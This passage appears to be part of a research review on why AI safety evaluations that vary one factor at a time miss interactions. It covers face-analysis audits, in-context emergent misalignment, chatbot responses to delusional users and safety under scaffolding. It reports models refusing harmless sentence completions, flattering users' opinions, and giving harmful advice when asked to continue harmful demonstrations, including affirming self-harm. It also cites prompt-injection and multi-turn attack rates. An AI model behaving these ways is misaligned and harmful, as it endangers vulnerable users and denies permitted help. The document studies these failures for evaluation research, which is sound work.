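| Everything | 200 | 0.4% |

A marginal rate limits the rate in each cell, but only loosely. If the 20 self-harm cells are weighted equally, none can have an unsafe rate above 20 times the rate for self-harm as a whole. To guarantee that no self-harm cell exceeds 5 percent, the category's rate would have to be at most 0.25 percent. A category rate of 4 percent could mean one cell at 80 percent and the rest at zero, or all 20 cells at 4 percent, and a developer would need to respond to these cases very differently.

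*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker example, a classifier that gives a positive label to every black man and every white woman and to no one else. In a population evenly divided by race and gender, it labels half of men, half of women, half of black people and half of white people positive, but the rate for each combination of race and gender is either 0 or 100 percent. Kearns and colleagues also found less extreme versions of this pattern in classifiers trained on real data with standard methods.

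A developer may instead report the worst level of a factor, for example that the unsafe rate in the worst harm category is 4 percent. This rules out a higher average in any other category, but individual cells can still be much worse, and the worst cell may not be in the worst category. If the model also had a 5 percent unsafe rate in each of the 20 cells about illegal drugs, drugs would be the worst category. A developer who investigated only that category would find no cell above 5 percent and would miss the self-harm cell at 80 percent.

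*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) describes the same mistake for fairness, which is to assume that a classifier's overall unfairness is below some limit because its unfairness on each attribute is. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, unfairness is zero for race alone and for gender alone, so taking the larger of the two values would completely miss the unfairness to combinations of race and gender.

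### How weights change an average

An average unsafe rate is the sum of each cell's rate multiplied by its weight, where the weights add up to 1. Every cell in the table above has a weight of 1/200. The bad cell would add 4 percentage points to the overall rate if it made up 5 percent of messages, but 0.0008 points if it made up one message in 100,000.

The weights in a test set depend on how many prompts the tester includes for each cell, while in real use they depend on what people ask. Testers often make the two differ on purpose, because a test of typical traffic would contain few difficult requests. OpenAI built its set of challenging conversations for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models had not yet handled ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported results on challenging prompts and estimated the rate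 of disallowed content in a sample designed to resemble real traffic. Challenging prompts are better for finding weaknesses, and a sample that resembles real traffic is better for estimating how often users encounter them.

Knowing how often each factor occurs isn't enough to calculate how often a combination occurs. If 10 percent of messages are fictional and 10 percent come late in a conversation, the share that are both could be anything from 0 to 10 percent. It would be 1 percent if the two were independent, but people who write stories with a model may well have longer conversations than people who ask quick questions. A developer therefore needs to count the combinations directly.

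The way people use a model can also change after its release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that data from a trial release can reduce the mismatch between test prompts and real ones, but can't account for changes over time.

### Gender Shades

An audit of commercial face-analysis software provides a historical example with real data. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three systems that label a face as male or female. Their test set contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. They found these error rates, in percent:

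| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The marginal rates showed that every system did worse on women and on people with darker skin. But they greatly understated the problem for darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3 percent of the test set and at least 61 percent of each system's errors. For Face++, skin type made almost no difference among men, while darker skin raised the error rate among women from 6.0 to 34.5 percent, an interaction of 28.6 percentage points.

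The results for South African members of parliament fit each premise of the faulty argument. Microsoft's system made no errors on lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women or darker-skinned men, but it misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. It would have scored perfectly on a test that started from lighter-skinned men and changed one factor at a time. Only 91 of the 437 South African images showed people with lighter skin, so the true error rates for the two lighter-skinned groups could be a few percent, but that is far too little to account for the result.

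Buolamwini and Gebru examined the South African images separately because their quality was consistent, which made poor photographs an unlikely explanation. They also cautioned that skin color itself might not be the cause, since darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were less common in the systems' training data. A large interaction therefore shows which group a system fails on, but not why.

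The audit also shows how a subgroup's share of the test set affects the overall error rate. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of IJB-A, an older benchmark. At that share, Microsoft's 20.8 percent error rate for them would have added 0.9 points to its overall error rate, compared with 4.4 points in the new test set.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the systems in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Reducing errors for the worst-served group had therefore also improved the average. But IBM's system still misclassified about 17 percent of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their overall error rates were 8.7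 and 6.6 percent, but they misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests that the audit prompted the improvements, but it can't prove this, because no one had tested the Amazon and Kairos systems on these images in 2017.

### The case for single-factor tests

Any failure found by testing one factor at a time disproves a claim of robustness, and its cause is easier to trace because only one factor has changed. This method also requires testing fewer cells. With 20,000 responses, an evaluator could collect 100 in each of the 200 cells or almost 1,200 in each of the 17, and the larger samples would measure those 17 rates much more precisely.

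Single-factor results can also help predict combinations if most effects are simple. An evaluator who measured the odds ratio for each change could multiply the odds ratios to estimate the rate in every untested cell. In the earlier example with three tenfold increases, this would correctly predict a 50 percent unsafe rate. The evaluator would need to record the actual rates, not just whether each test met the 1 percent limit, and see enough failures to measure small rates accurately. The prediction would still miss any interaction in the odds, such as two safeguards that each compensate for the loss of the other.

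Dangerous combinations may also be rare, but rare failures can still affect many questions. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) found this in two models that answer questions about images. On questions where the models had passed every single-change test, they failed fewer than 0.6 percent of combined tests, but they failed at least one combined test on more than a quarter of those questions.

Some current models rarely fail overall, but a low average failure rate can still hide a combination of conditions under which a model fails often. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of attempts to redirect it through instructions hidden in outside content, and 99.99 percent of attempts to override its higher-priority instructions. If each test covered 200 equally weighted combinations of conditions, the failure rate for a single combination could be as high as 42 percent in the first test, but no higher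 than 2 percent in the second.

These limits apply only to the conditions in the test, and a high score may mean the prompts have become too easy. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content. It judged that the test could no longer show further progress and introduced a harder one.

The scale of use also makes low rates less reassuring. Jones and colleagues note that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while language models process billions a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query produces about one harmful response a day at a million queries a day. If a service handled a billion messages a day and one in 100,000 fell in the 80 percent cell,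 the model would give 8,000 unsafe responses there a day, but its average unsafe rate would rise by only 0.0008 percentage points.

Some users also search for weak points, which changes the weights. Someone who sent requests to the 200 cells at random would have a 0.4 percent chance of an unsafe response on each attempt, but about a 55 percent chance of at least one in 200 attempts. After finding the bad cell, that person could keep using it, with an 80 percent chance of success each time, and tell others about it. An average based on ordinary traffic would then greatly underestimate how often the model fails for these users.

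## Evidence that content, framing and conversation act together

Single-factor tests miss little if interactions in real models are small. Several studies from 2026 measured interactions directly, mostly by keeping the substance of a message the same while changing its presentation or what came before it. Some of the interactions they found are very large, but these appear only in some models.

### The same harmful answers as examples or as documents

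In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that picks up one narrow kind of bad behavior begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first observed it in models further trained on bad examples, but bad examples in a prompt can also cause it without further training.

Liu and colleagues placed eight harmful answers, such as reckless financial advice, before a test question in one of two formats. In the demonstration version, each answer followed its question, as if the model had written it, and the prompt ended with a space for the next response. The document version presented the same answers word for word as excerpts to consult, without their questions. The 64 test questions covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, though some came close to money, health or physical risk.

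The main experiment used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ten separate sets of eight answers about finance and ten about extreme sports. This produced 640 responses for each version of each subject. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

In finance, 30.6 percent of responses were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6 percent after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points (95 percent interval roughly 20 to 41). In sports, the rates were 32.3 and 0.8 percent, a gap of 31.6 points (95 percent interval roughly 22 to 42). One test question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations, the model told them to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. After documents, it suggested learning a few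 phrases of the language and getting to know people gradually.

The gap appeared in all twenty sets of answers and ranged from 11 to 44 points. It was nearly as large (27.4 and 30.0 points) when Liu and colleagues dropped every question close to money, danger, health or crime, so the model was not just repeating bad financial advice when asked about finance. When they wrote the prompts in four layouts and used 35 new questions that were more likely to draw out bad traits, the gaps were 51 to 68 points.

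Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so the researchers tried eight presentations of one set of financial advice. The rate of misaligned responses depended on whether the prompt treated the advice as behavior to continue. The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. When a label described the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples or as cases involving other people, at most 0.8 percent of responses were misaligned. When the advice was presented as a log of the model's earlier responses, the rate was 3.9 percent. Adding a request to continue in the same manner raised it to 52.3 percent for the log and 68.0 percent for the documents.

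### Why harmful content was necessary but not sufficient

These comparisons all used harmful text, so they could not show whether a request to continue was risky in itself. To find out, Liu and colleagues crossed content with framing. The documents contained either harmful or safe material on the same subject, and the prompt either presented them neutrally or asked the model to continue in their style. A third subject, false beliefs, used common misconceptions in place of dangerous advice. Each cell contained 128 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, with these percentages misaligned:

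| Subject | Safe, neutral | Safe, continue | Harmful or false, neutral | Harmful or false, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.4 |
| Sports | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 53.9 |
| False beliefs | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

In finance, safe, neutral documents produce no misaligned responses. Changing only the content or only the framing still produces none, but changing both makes 66.4 percent of responses misaligned. The interaction is therefore 66.4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 66.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 55.5 to 76.6. A tester who started from safe, neutral documents and changed one factor at a time would have found no failures in finance.

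Harmful content was necessary but not sufficient for misaligned responses in this experiment. The request to continue never produced a misaligned response with safe documents, and harmful documents had almost no effect under neutral framing. Harmful content was necessary only for the conditions in the table, because a prompt that described a reckless character, without any examples, produced 68.8 percent misaligned responses in finance. Misalignment required some description of bad behavior, but not necessarily these documents.

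Where the observed rate was zero, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, but that uncertainty is small next to an interaction of 66 percentage points. However, the interaction can't be estimated on the odds scale because of the zeros.

The original safe documents were also about half as long as the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote them to be within two words of the harmful versions' length and repeated the experiment on questions unrelated to the documents. Harmful documents with a request to continue gave a rate of 54.3 percent in both finance and sports, and no other combination exceeded 1.4 percent.

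The model may simply have followed instructions, behaving badly when asked to continue bad behavior and well when asked to continue good behavior. That matches the pattern in the table, and Liu and colleagues accept that their results fit this explanation. It explains less of the gap between demonstrations and documents, because the prompts in the four-layout test never asked the model to imitate anything. For a developer deciding what to test, where the failures occur matters more than why, and they occur in the same places whether or not this explanation is correct.

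The pattern also appeared when a search program chose the documents from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. On questions about the documents' subject, 1.0 percent of finance answers and 2.6 percent of sports answers were unsafe under neutral framing. With a request to continue, these rates rose to 18.8 and 54.5 percent. The spread to unrelated questions was much weaker in finance, and the difference there was not statistically significant.

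### The source of earlier text

Earlier text in a conversation can be the model's own replies or the output of a tool, such as a database search. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers in each place and crossed this with the request to continue. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and a second model, Grok 4.1, with 105 responses in each cell. These percentages were misaligned:

| Model and subject | Own replies, neutral | Own replies, continue | Tool output, neutral | Tool output, continue |
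|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok, finance | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Grok, sports | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 1.9 |

For Gemini, the request to continue had about the same effect whether the harmful text was in the model's own reply or came from a tool. The interactions were 2.9 and 0 points, though the intervals were wide enough to include an interaction of 10 to 16 points. Grok continued its own harmful replies but largely ignored the request when the same text came from a tool, giving interactions of 34.3 and 17.1 points. A tester who gave Grok harmful text only through tools would have concluded that the model was robust to it.

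The intervals for Grok lie above zero, but a separate significance test gave P = .031 in both subjects, and correcting for multiple tests raised these values to .094 and .063. The test divided the questions into seven groups and compared the result with all 128 ways of reversing the groups' signs, so its P value could not fall below about .016. The results are good evidence that Grok responds differently to the two sources, but a test with more groups of questions would be more conclusive.

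### Human checks and models without the gap

Interactions could also appear because the judge makes more mistakes in some cells than in others. To check this, two people labeled 320 responses from the main experiment without knowing which version had produced them, and a third resolved their six disagreements. By their labels, 31.3 percent of finance responses and 26.3 percent of sports responses were misaligned after demonstrations, compared with 0 percent for finance and 1.3 percent for sports after documents. The judge's rates for the same responses were 27.5 percent for finance and 26.3 percent for sports after demonstrations, and 0 percent for both after documents.

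One person then checked 80 responses from the later experiments, a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. This person agreed with all 14 of the judge's misaligned labels and found 20 more misaligned responses. Of Gemini's 11 sampled responses to a request to continue, the person labeled all of them misaligned and the judge only 2. The judge missed failures only in cells with such a request or a similar one, not in neutral cells, so its errors probably made the interactions look smaller than they were.

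GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses after either demonstrations or documents. These tests had only 32 responses per cell, which is enough to rule out a gap as large as Gemini's but not a small one. A model that gives misaligned responses 6 percent of the time would still give none in about one of every seven samples of 32. In a larger test, 6.2 percent of Kimi K2.5's responses were misaligned after demonstrations of false beliefs, and none were after documents. Various smaller Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with up to 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent.

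### Delusional framing and the stage of distress

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) studied an interaction that could affect people who seek support from chatbots. They simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and users in psychological distress. They compared users who also held a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that God had given them a mission, with versions of the same users who were equally distressed but not delusional.

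Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, played 30 users whose stories combined features of 40 reported cases. Each 16-turn conversation moved from ordinary chat through mild and moderate distress to four final turns in which the user hinted at harming themselves or someone else. A judge recorded whether each reply directed the user to professional, medical, psychological or social support, which Aquilina and colleagues call a safety intervention. The judge agreed closely with human annotators on this measure.

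Across all six models, delusional framing raised the odds of an intervention during mild distress, with an odds ratio of 1.62. At the harm stage, this ratio was multiplied by 0.39, giving about 0.63, so the framing lowered the odds of an intervention by more than a third. This is a crossover interaction because the framing's effect reversed when the danger was higher.

The reduction at the harm stage is better supported than the increase during mild distress. Delusional messages were longer than the others and used different vocabulary. When Aquilina and colleagues adjusted for a full set of these differences, the odds ratio for mild distress fell to 1.12, which is not distinguishable from 1, while the odds ratio for the harm stage was still about 0.59. The size of the change also depends on which model is the judge. With Llama-3.3-70B, the multiplier was 0.72. If the odds ratio for mild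 distress had still been 1.62, the odds ratio at the harm stage would have been about 1.17, so the effect would have weakened but not reversed.

The combined result also hides large differences between models. These are the shares of replies at the harm stage that contained an intervention, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Model | Distress only | Distress and delusion | Difference |
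|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% | +8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% | −9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% | −24 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% | −30 |

At the harm stage, delusional framing had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. For OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, it reduced the share of conversations with at least one intervention from 66 to 22 percent. In one conversation, a user described hitting his own head, and OLMo urged him to call someone who could help. When the matching delusional user described the same act as a spiritual discipline, OLMo called this "a beautiful and profound way to look at it."

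The regression behind the crossover gave each model its own baseline but assumed that delusional framing had the same effect on all of them. The crossover could therefore come from different models at different stages, even if no single model reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened earlier with delusional users, in 67 percent of replies at the first mild turn, which raised the combined odds during mild distress. By the harm stage it had no room to improve, and the combined result reflected the drops in OLMo and Qwen.

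The weaker models failed even though they recognized the user's distress. When prompted to rate it before replying, they rated at least 88 percent of the final delusional turns as moderate distress, the highest rating available. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each reply accepting a delusional premise makes it harder for the model to object later. In a sample of 50 matched pairs of conversations, they looked at harm-stage replies that followed at least four consecutive replies accepting the user's premises. Models intervened in 24 percent of these when the user was delusional and 60 percent when the user was not. This is only a correlation, and models that readily accept premises may also rarely intervene for other reasons.

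### A null result for pacing and a prompt that stopped helping

Aquilina and colleagues also varied how quickly distress grew. One schedule divided the turns equally among the four stages, another kept the user in moderate distress for eight turns, and another did the same with mild distress. Pacing had no detectable effect on the average outcome. However, the analysis tested pacing only as a separate factor, not whether its effect depended on delusional framing. A slow build-up might still matter for delusional users, for example by giving a model more chances to accept their premises.

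The prompt that asked models to assess distress before replying was also meant as a safeguard. With distressed users who were not delusional, it reduced the odds of a worse score for enabling harm (odds ratio 0.36). Delusional framing multiplied this ratio by 2.69, giving 0.97, so the benefit disappeared. The prompt did increase interventions overall, but a developer who tested it only on ordinary distress would have wrongly expected it to keep models from enabling harm with delusional users too.

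A different prompt, which asked the model to look for delusions and then recommend a response, did reduce how often models confirmed delusional beliefs. These prompt experiments covered only the four open models. Because the simulated users reacted to each reply, conversations diverged under different prompts, and the results combine each prompt's direct effect with its effect on what the user said next.

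Simulation limits the other results as well. A user simulator can give matched delusional and non-delusional users the same level of distress, which would be impossible with real people. But its messages are more stylized than real ones, and its 16-turn conversations are much shorter than those in many of the reported cases.

### Harm category and framing

The evidence on harm category and framing is thinner. Some of it comes from an early experiment in which Liu and colleagues used one set of eight answers for each subject. After demonstrations, 40.0 percent of Gemini's responses were misaligned for financial advice and 27.0 percent for sports, but only 4.7 percent for medical advice. After documents, all three rates were zero. The effect of framing was about 35 percentage points larger for finance than for medicine, so a tester who used only medical examples would have seen little effect.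 With only one set per subject, though, the particular examples could explain the difference.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested how a model treats ordinary users with harmless requests. They asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with the user's identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive." Others omitted the identity and gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. The model should have completed every sentence, so a high refusal rate is a failure.

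When the prompt stated the user's identity, the model refused political prompts 8.2 percentage points more often than prompts about gender, and religious prompts 4.8 points more often. When the prompt did not state an identity, the model refused political prompts about as often as prompts about gender, and religious prompts 1.5 points less often than prompts about gender. The effect of topic therefore depended on how the prompt introduced the user.

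Haq and Saldías attribute the change mainly to dialect, but their counts suggest that the introductory sentence mattered more. Almost all of the 1,743 refusals were indirect, such as a request to "provide the full prompt," and only 38 cited a policy or refused outright. The model gave 630 indirect refusals when the user stated that he was Black, compared with 116 for African American Vernacular English and 95 for plain standard English with no introduction. Only Singlish had fewer than plain English, with 16. The extra sentence may have made it harder for the model to tell that the fragment was the text to complete. If so, the interaction is real but has little to do with safety training. The study's other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so the refusal results come from one model.

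The kind of request can also interact with framing. *DeflectBench* (2026) measures whether models will write misleading arguments. When asked directly, Claude usually refused to write personal attacks but agreed to write red herrings and whataboutism, which deflects criticism by pointing to someone else's faults. This difference disappeared under a framing called "coach". The subject of the claim made little difference to refusals. A study that varied only the subject would therefore have found that content hardly mattered, even though the kind of argument mattered a great deal when Claude was asked directly.

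Other studies report results by category or framing but leave the interaction uncertain. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests requests that would violate research integrity. For the most overt requests, refusal rates in three scientific fields ranged only from 77.3 to 82.1 percent. Refusals became less common as requests became more covert, and the fields could still differ on covert requests. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks in some harm categories seem to pose little danger as single messages but can succeed much more often in conversations. This finding rests on a comparison of rates, not a formal test of the interaction.

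*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) reports rates that suggest framing affects some models more than others. The study gave seven small models 653 ambiguous mental health messages, each written in six framings. When the message resembled formal documentation, 63 percent of Gemma-9B's responses read more into the user's state than the message supported. Qwen-1.5B changed much less between framings. The data were suited to testing for an interaction between framing and model, but the regression included the two only as separate predictors, so it estimated one effect of each framing across all models.

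### Whether longer conversations are riskier

Studies have found opposite effects of conversation length. In the cancer experiment by Kouzy and colleagues, 14.7 percent of single-turn conversations were unsafe but only 5.2 percent of multi-turn ones. In *TAF-MED* (2026), which covers users who say they intend to treat themselves, the first reply was unsafe in 26.4 percent of 4,000 conversations, the second in 63.0 percent and the third in 53.1 percent.

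The cancer experiment changed only whether the model could see the earlier messages, whereas the later turns in *TAF-MED* contained new follow-up questions, some much harder to answer safely than others. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the second reply was unsafe 21.5 percent of the time after a question about obtaining the treatment, but 79.9 percent after a question about what other people do. The increase across turns therefore reflects the content of the added messages as well as their number.

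*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) covers the separate case of hostile users. Safety declined as a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help, but the study does not identify accumulated context as the only cause.

In other studies, the user's situation becomes more serious as the conversation gets longer. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages from a user who gradually became psychotic, with one message for each simulated day. Human raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as a mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did.

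The models that became safer late in the conversation may have responded to the clearer signs of psychosis in the later messages rather than to the conversation's length. Sending the day-22 message at the start of a new conversation would help separate the two effects. Each model had only one conversation, so some of the differences in timing could be chance.

The effect of conversation length can also depend on the model and the type of conversation. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths. Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations grew longer, in every type of conversation. Qwen2.5 became less accurate in misleading conversations and less likely to abstain. These results concern accuracy, not safety, but they include opposite effects of length that averaging over models or conversation types would hide.

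More material in a prompt doesn't always strengthen a harmful pattern. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini with different numbers of financial demonstrations. About 40 percent of its coherent responses were misaligned after two to eight demonstrations, but only 7.8 percent were after 64. Gemini also refused more often when the prompts were longer. The researchers used a single set of demonstrations, so the drop could be due to which ones they added, not just how many.

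Some of the disagreement is about whether to count unsafe replies or conversations that contain one. In *TAF-MED*, 26.4 percent of conversations began with an unsafe reply, and 71.6 percent contained at least one. If every reply had the same failure rate as the first and failures were independent, about 60 percent of three-turn conversations would still contain a failure (1 − 0.736³ ≈ 0.60). The rate per conversation therefore rises with length even when the model does not become less safe. That rate matters more to a user whom a single bad reply could harm, but the rate per reply is needed to tell whether the model's behavior changed.

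### Few tests of all three factors

Most of these experiments cross two factors and leave the third fixed or only partly varied:

| Study | Content | Framing | Conversational context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, documents | Harmful or safe | Neutral or continue | Fixed |
| Liu and colleagues, earlier text | Harmful only | Neutral or continue | Model's replies or tool output |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Three delusion themes, each with its own users | Delusional or not | Stage and pacing of distress |
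| Haq and Saldías | Four topics | Stated identity or none, with three forms of English | Single messages |
| Kouzy and colleagues | Alternative or standard treatment | Positive or negative | Single-turn or multi-turn |

Only Kouzy and colleagues fully crossed content, framing and conversational context, and they did so for two types of treatment within one medical subject. Liu and colleagues came close with two separate experiments, but they never put safe answers in the model's earlier replies or the tool output. Their role experiment crosses three factors if the model counts as a factor. In finance, the interaction between source and request was about 31 points larger for Grok than for Gemini.

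Aquilina and colleagues report how the theme of the delusion affected each model, but only for delusional users. At the harm stage, OLMo intervened in 22 percent of replies to users who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot and 5 percent of replies to users with spiritual delusions. Without the corresponding rates for non-delusional versions, we can't tell whether theme changed the effect of delusional framing or whether some users' problems were harder to handle in any framing. Haq and Saldías found a significant improvement when they let race, topic and the way of signaling identity interact, but their outcome was how closely responses matched Wikipedia, which measures quality, not safety.

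None of these experiments crossed a range of harm categories with several framings and several conversational contexts. They show that two factors can interact strongly in particular models, but provide little evidence of how often a third factor adds an interaction of its own. Some of the large effects come from small models, and the newest OpenAI and Google models in these tests were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

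Even within a single model, results for one combination of content, framing and conversation may not carry over to another. GPT-5.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents and kept directing delusional users to support. But in *DeflectBench*, its refusal rate for the same 80 claims differed by almost 100 percentage points between framings. It refused nearly every request from a user who claimed to be running a political campaign, but refused less often when the request did not name the fallacy.

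## Deployment software, answer format and judges as further factors

Companies that build products on a language model often put it inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. Most safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, call the model only once. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (David Gringras, March 2026, revised October 2026) compared six models' answers to the same questions when asked directly and inside three scaffolds. The effect of a scaffold depended on the model, the benchmark and the answer format. Some apparent effects came from the scoring. Other studies from 2026 show how much a judge's labels can vary with its instructions and the material it reads.

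### Three scaffolds and four benchmarks

The scaffolds are simple versions of common designs:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold sends the answer to a second copy of the model, which looks for bias, errors and unsafe content. The first copy can then revise its answer once.
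- Map-reduce has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate call and combine the results in a final call.

The BBQ benchmark tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. A third set, a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user's stated opinion.

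Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Putting 2,617 questions to six models, each called in four ways, gave 62,808 responses, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded responses were sycophancy answers that came from the wrong version of Gemini, so the study has no sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken all six.

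### Equivalence on average

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9 percent of responses were safe in direct use, 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 percent with map-reduce.

An ordinary significance test can't show that a scaffold makes no difference, because a study may be too small to detect a real effect. An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter, and checks whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, an effect passes if its 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

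Gringras set the margin at 2 percentage points. The interval was −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both fell within the margin. Both effects were significantly different from zero but too small to matter by that standard. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points (95 percent interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe response for every 14 questions.

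These results describe averages. The changes for each model, in percentage points, were:

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
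| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| All models | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

The multi-agent scaffold changed the safe rate by almost 4 points for three of the six models, but the gains and losses largely canceled out. Its average effect is therefore equivalent to zero, though its effect on GPT-5.2 probably isn't. Showing equivalence for a single model would also take more data. With about 2,600 responses per model and scaffold and a safe rate near 75 percent, the 90 percent interval for one model would extend about 2 points to either side if all responses were independent, so even a scaffold with no effect would barely pass the equivalence test. Asking the same questions in both conditions narrows the interval, but it remains wider than the interval for all the models pooled.

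Sycophancy is the clearest example of an average hiding opposite effects in different models. Averaged over five models, the map-reduce scaffold raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 percentage points, and the interval extended only slightly beyond the equivalence margin. On the same questions, however, the share fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent for Llama 4. These changes differ by 35.6 percentage points and go in opposite directions, which makes this a crossover interaction between model and scaffold.

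One possible reason is the smaller questions that the models wrote for themselves. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6 percent of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3 percent otherwise. Opus included such details for half of the questions and Llama for a quarter. Gringras found this correlation after the fact, and it may arise because the questions that lead a model to mention the user's politics are also the ones on which it agrees more readily.

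### Opposite effects within one benchmark

Pooling results across benchmarks also hides differences between them. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the score on BBQ by 7.6 points but raised it on TruthfulQA by 4.1 and on sycophancy by 2.1. ReAct passed the equivalence test on those three benchmarks but lowered the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 5.2 points.

BBQ gives the model a short passage and asks about the people in it. In some questions the passage contains the answer, and in others the correct response is that the passage doesn't say. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell only when the passage contained the answer, from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. It rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent when the passage lacked the answer. A reviewer that looks for bias may make a model too reluctant to draw any conclusion about a person, even a correct one.

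In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. When the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. Strongly worded instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by up to 18.7 points. Minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by no more than 4 points, so the extra calls alone don't explain the losses. The same kind of scaffold can therefore raise or lower scores depending on one line of its instructions and on what the benchmark measures.

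### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Map-reduce lowered scores the most on TruthfulQA (by 19.3 points) and BBQ (by 8.3 points), both of which use multiple-choice questions. Scores improved on XSTest and OR-Bench, which call for written answers. This pattern suggested that the scaffold was changing the format of the questions.

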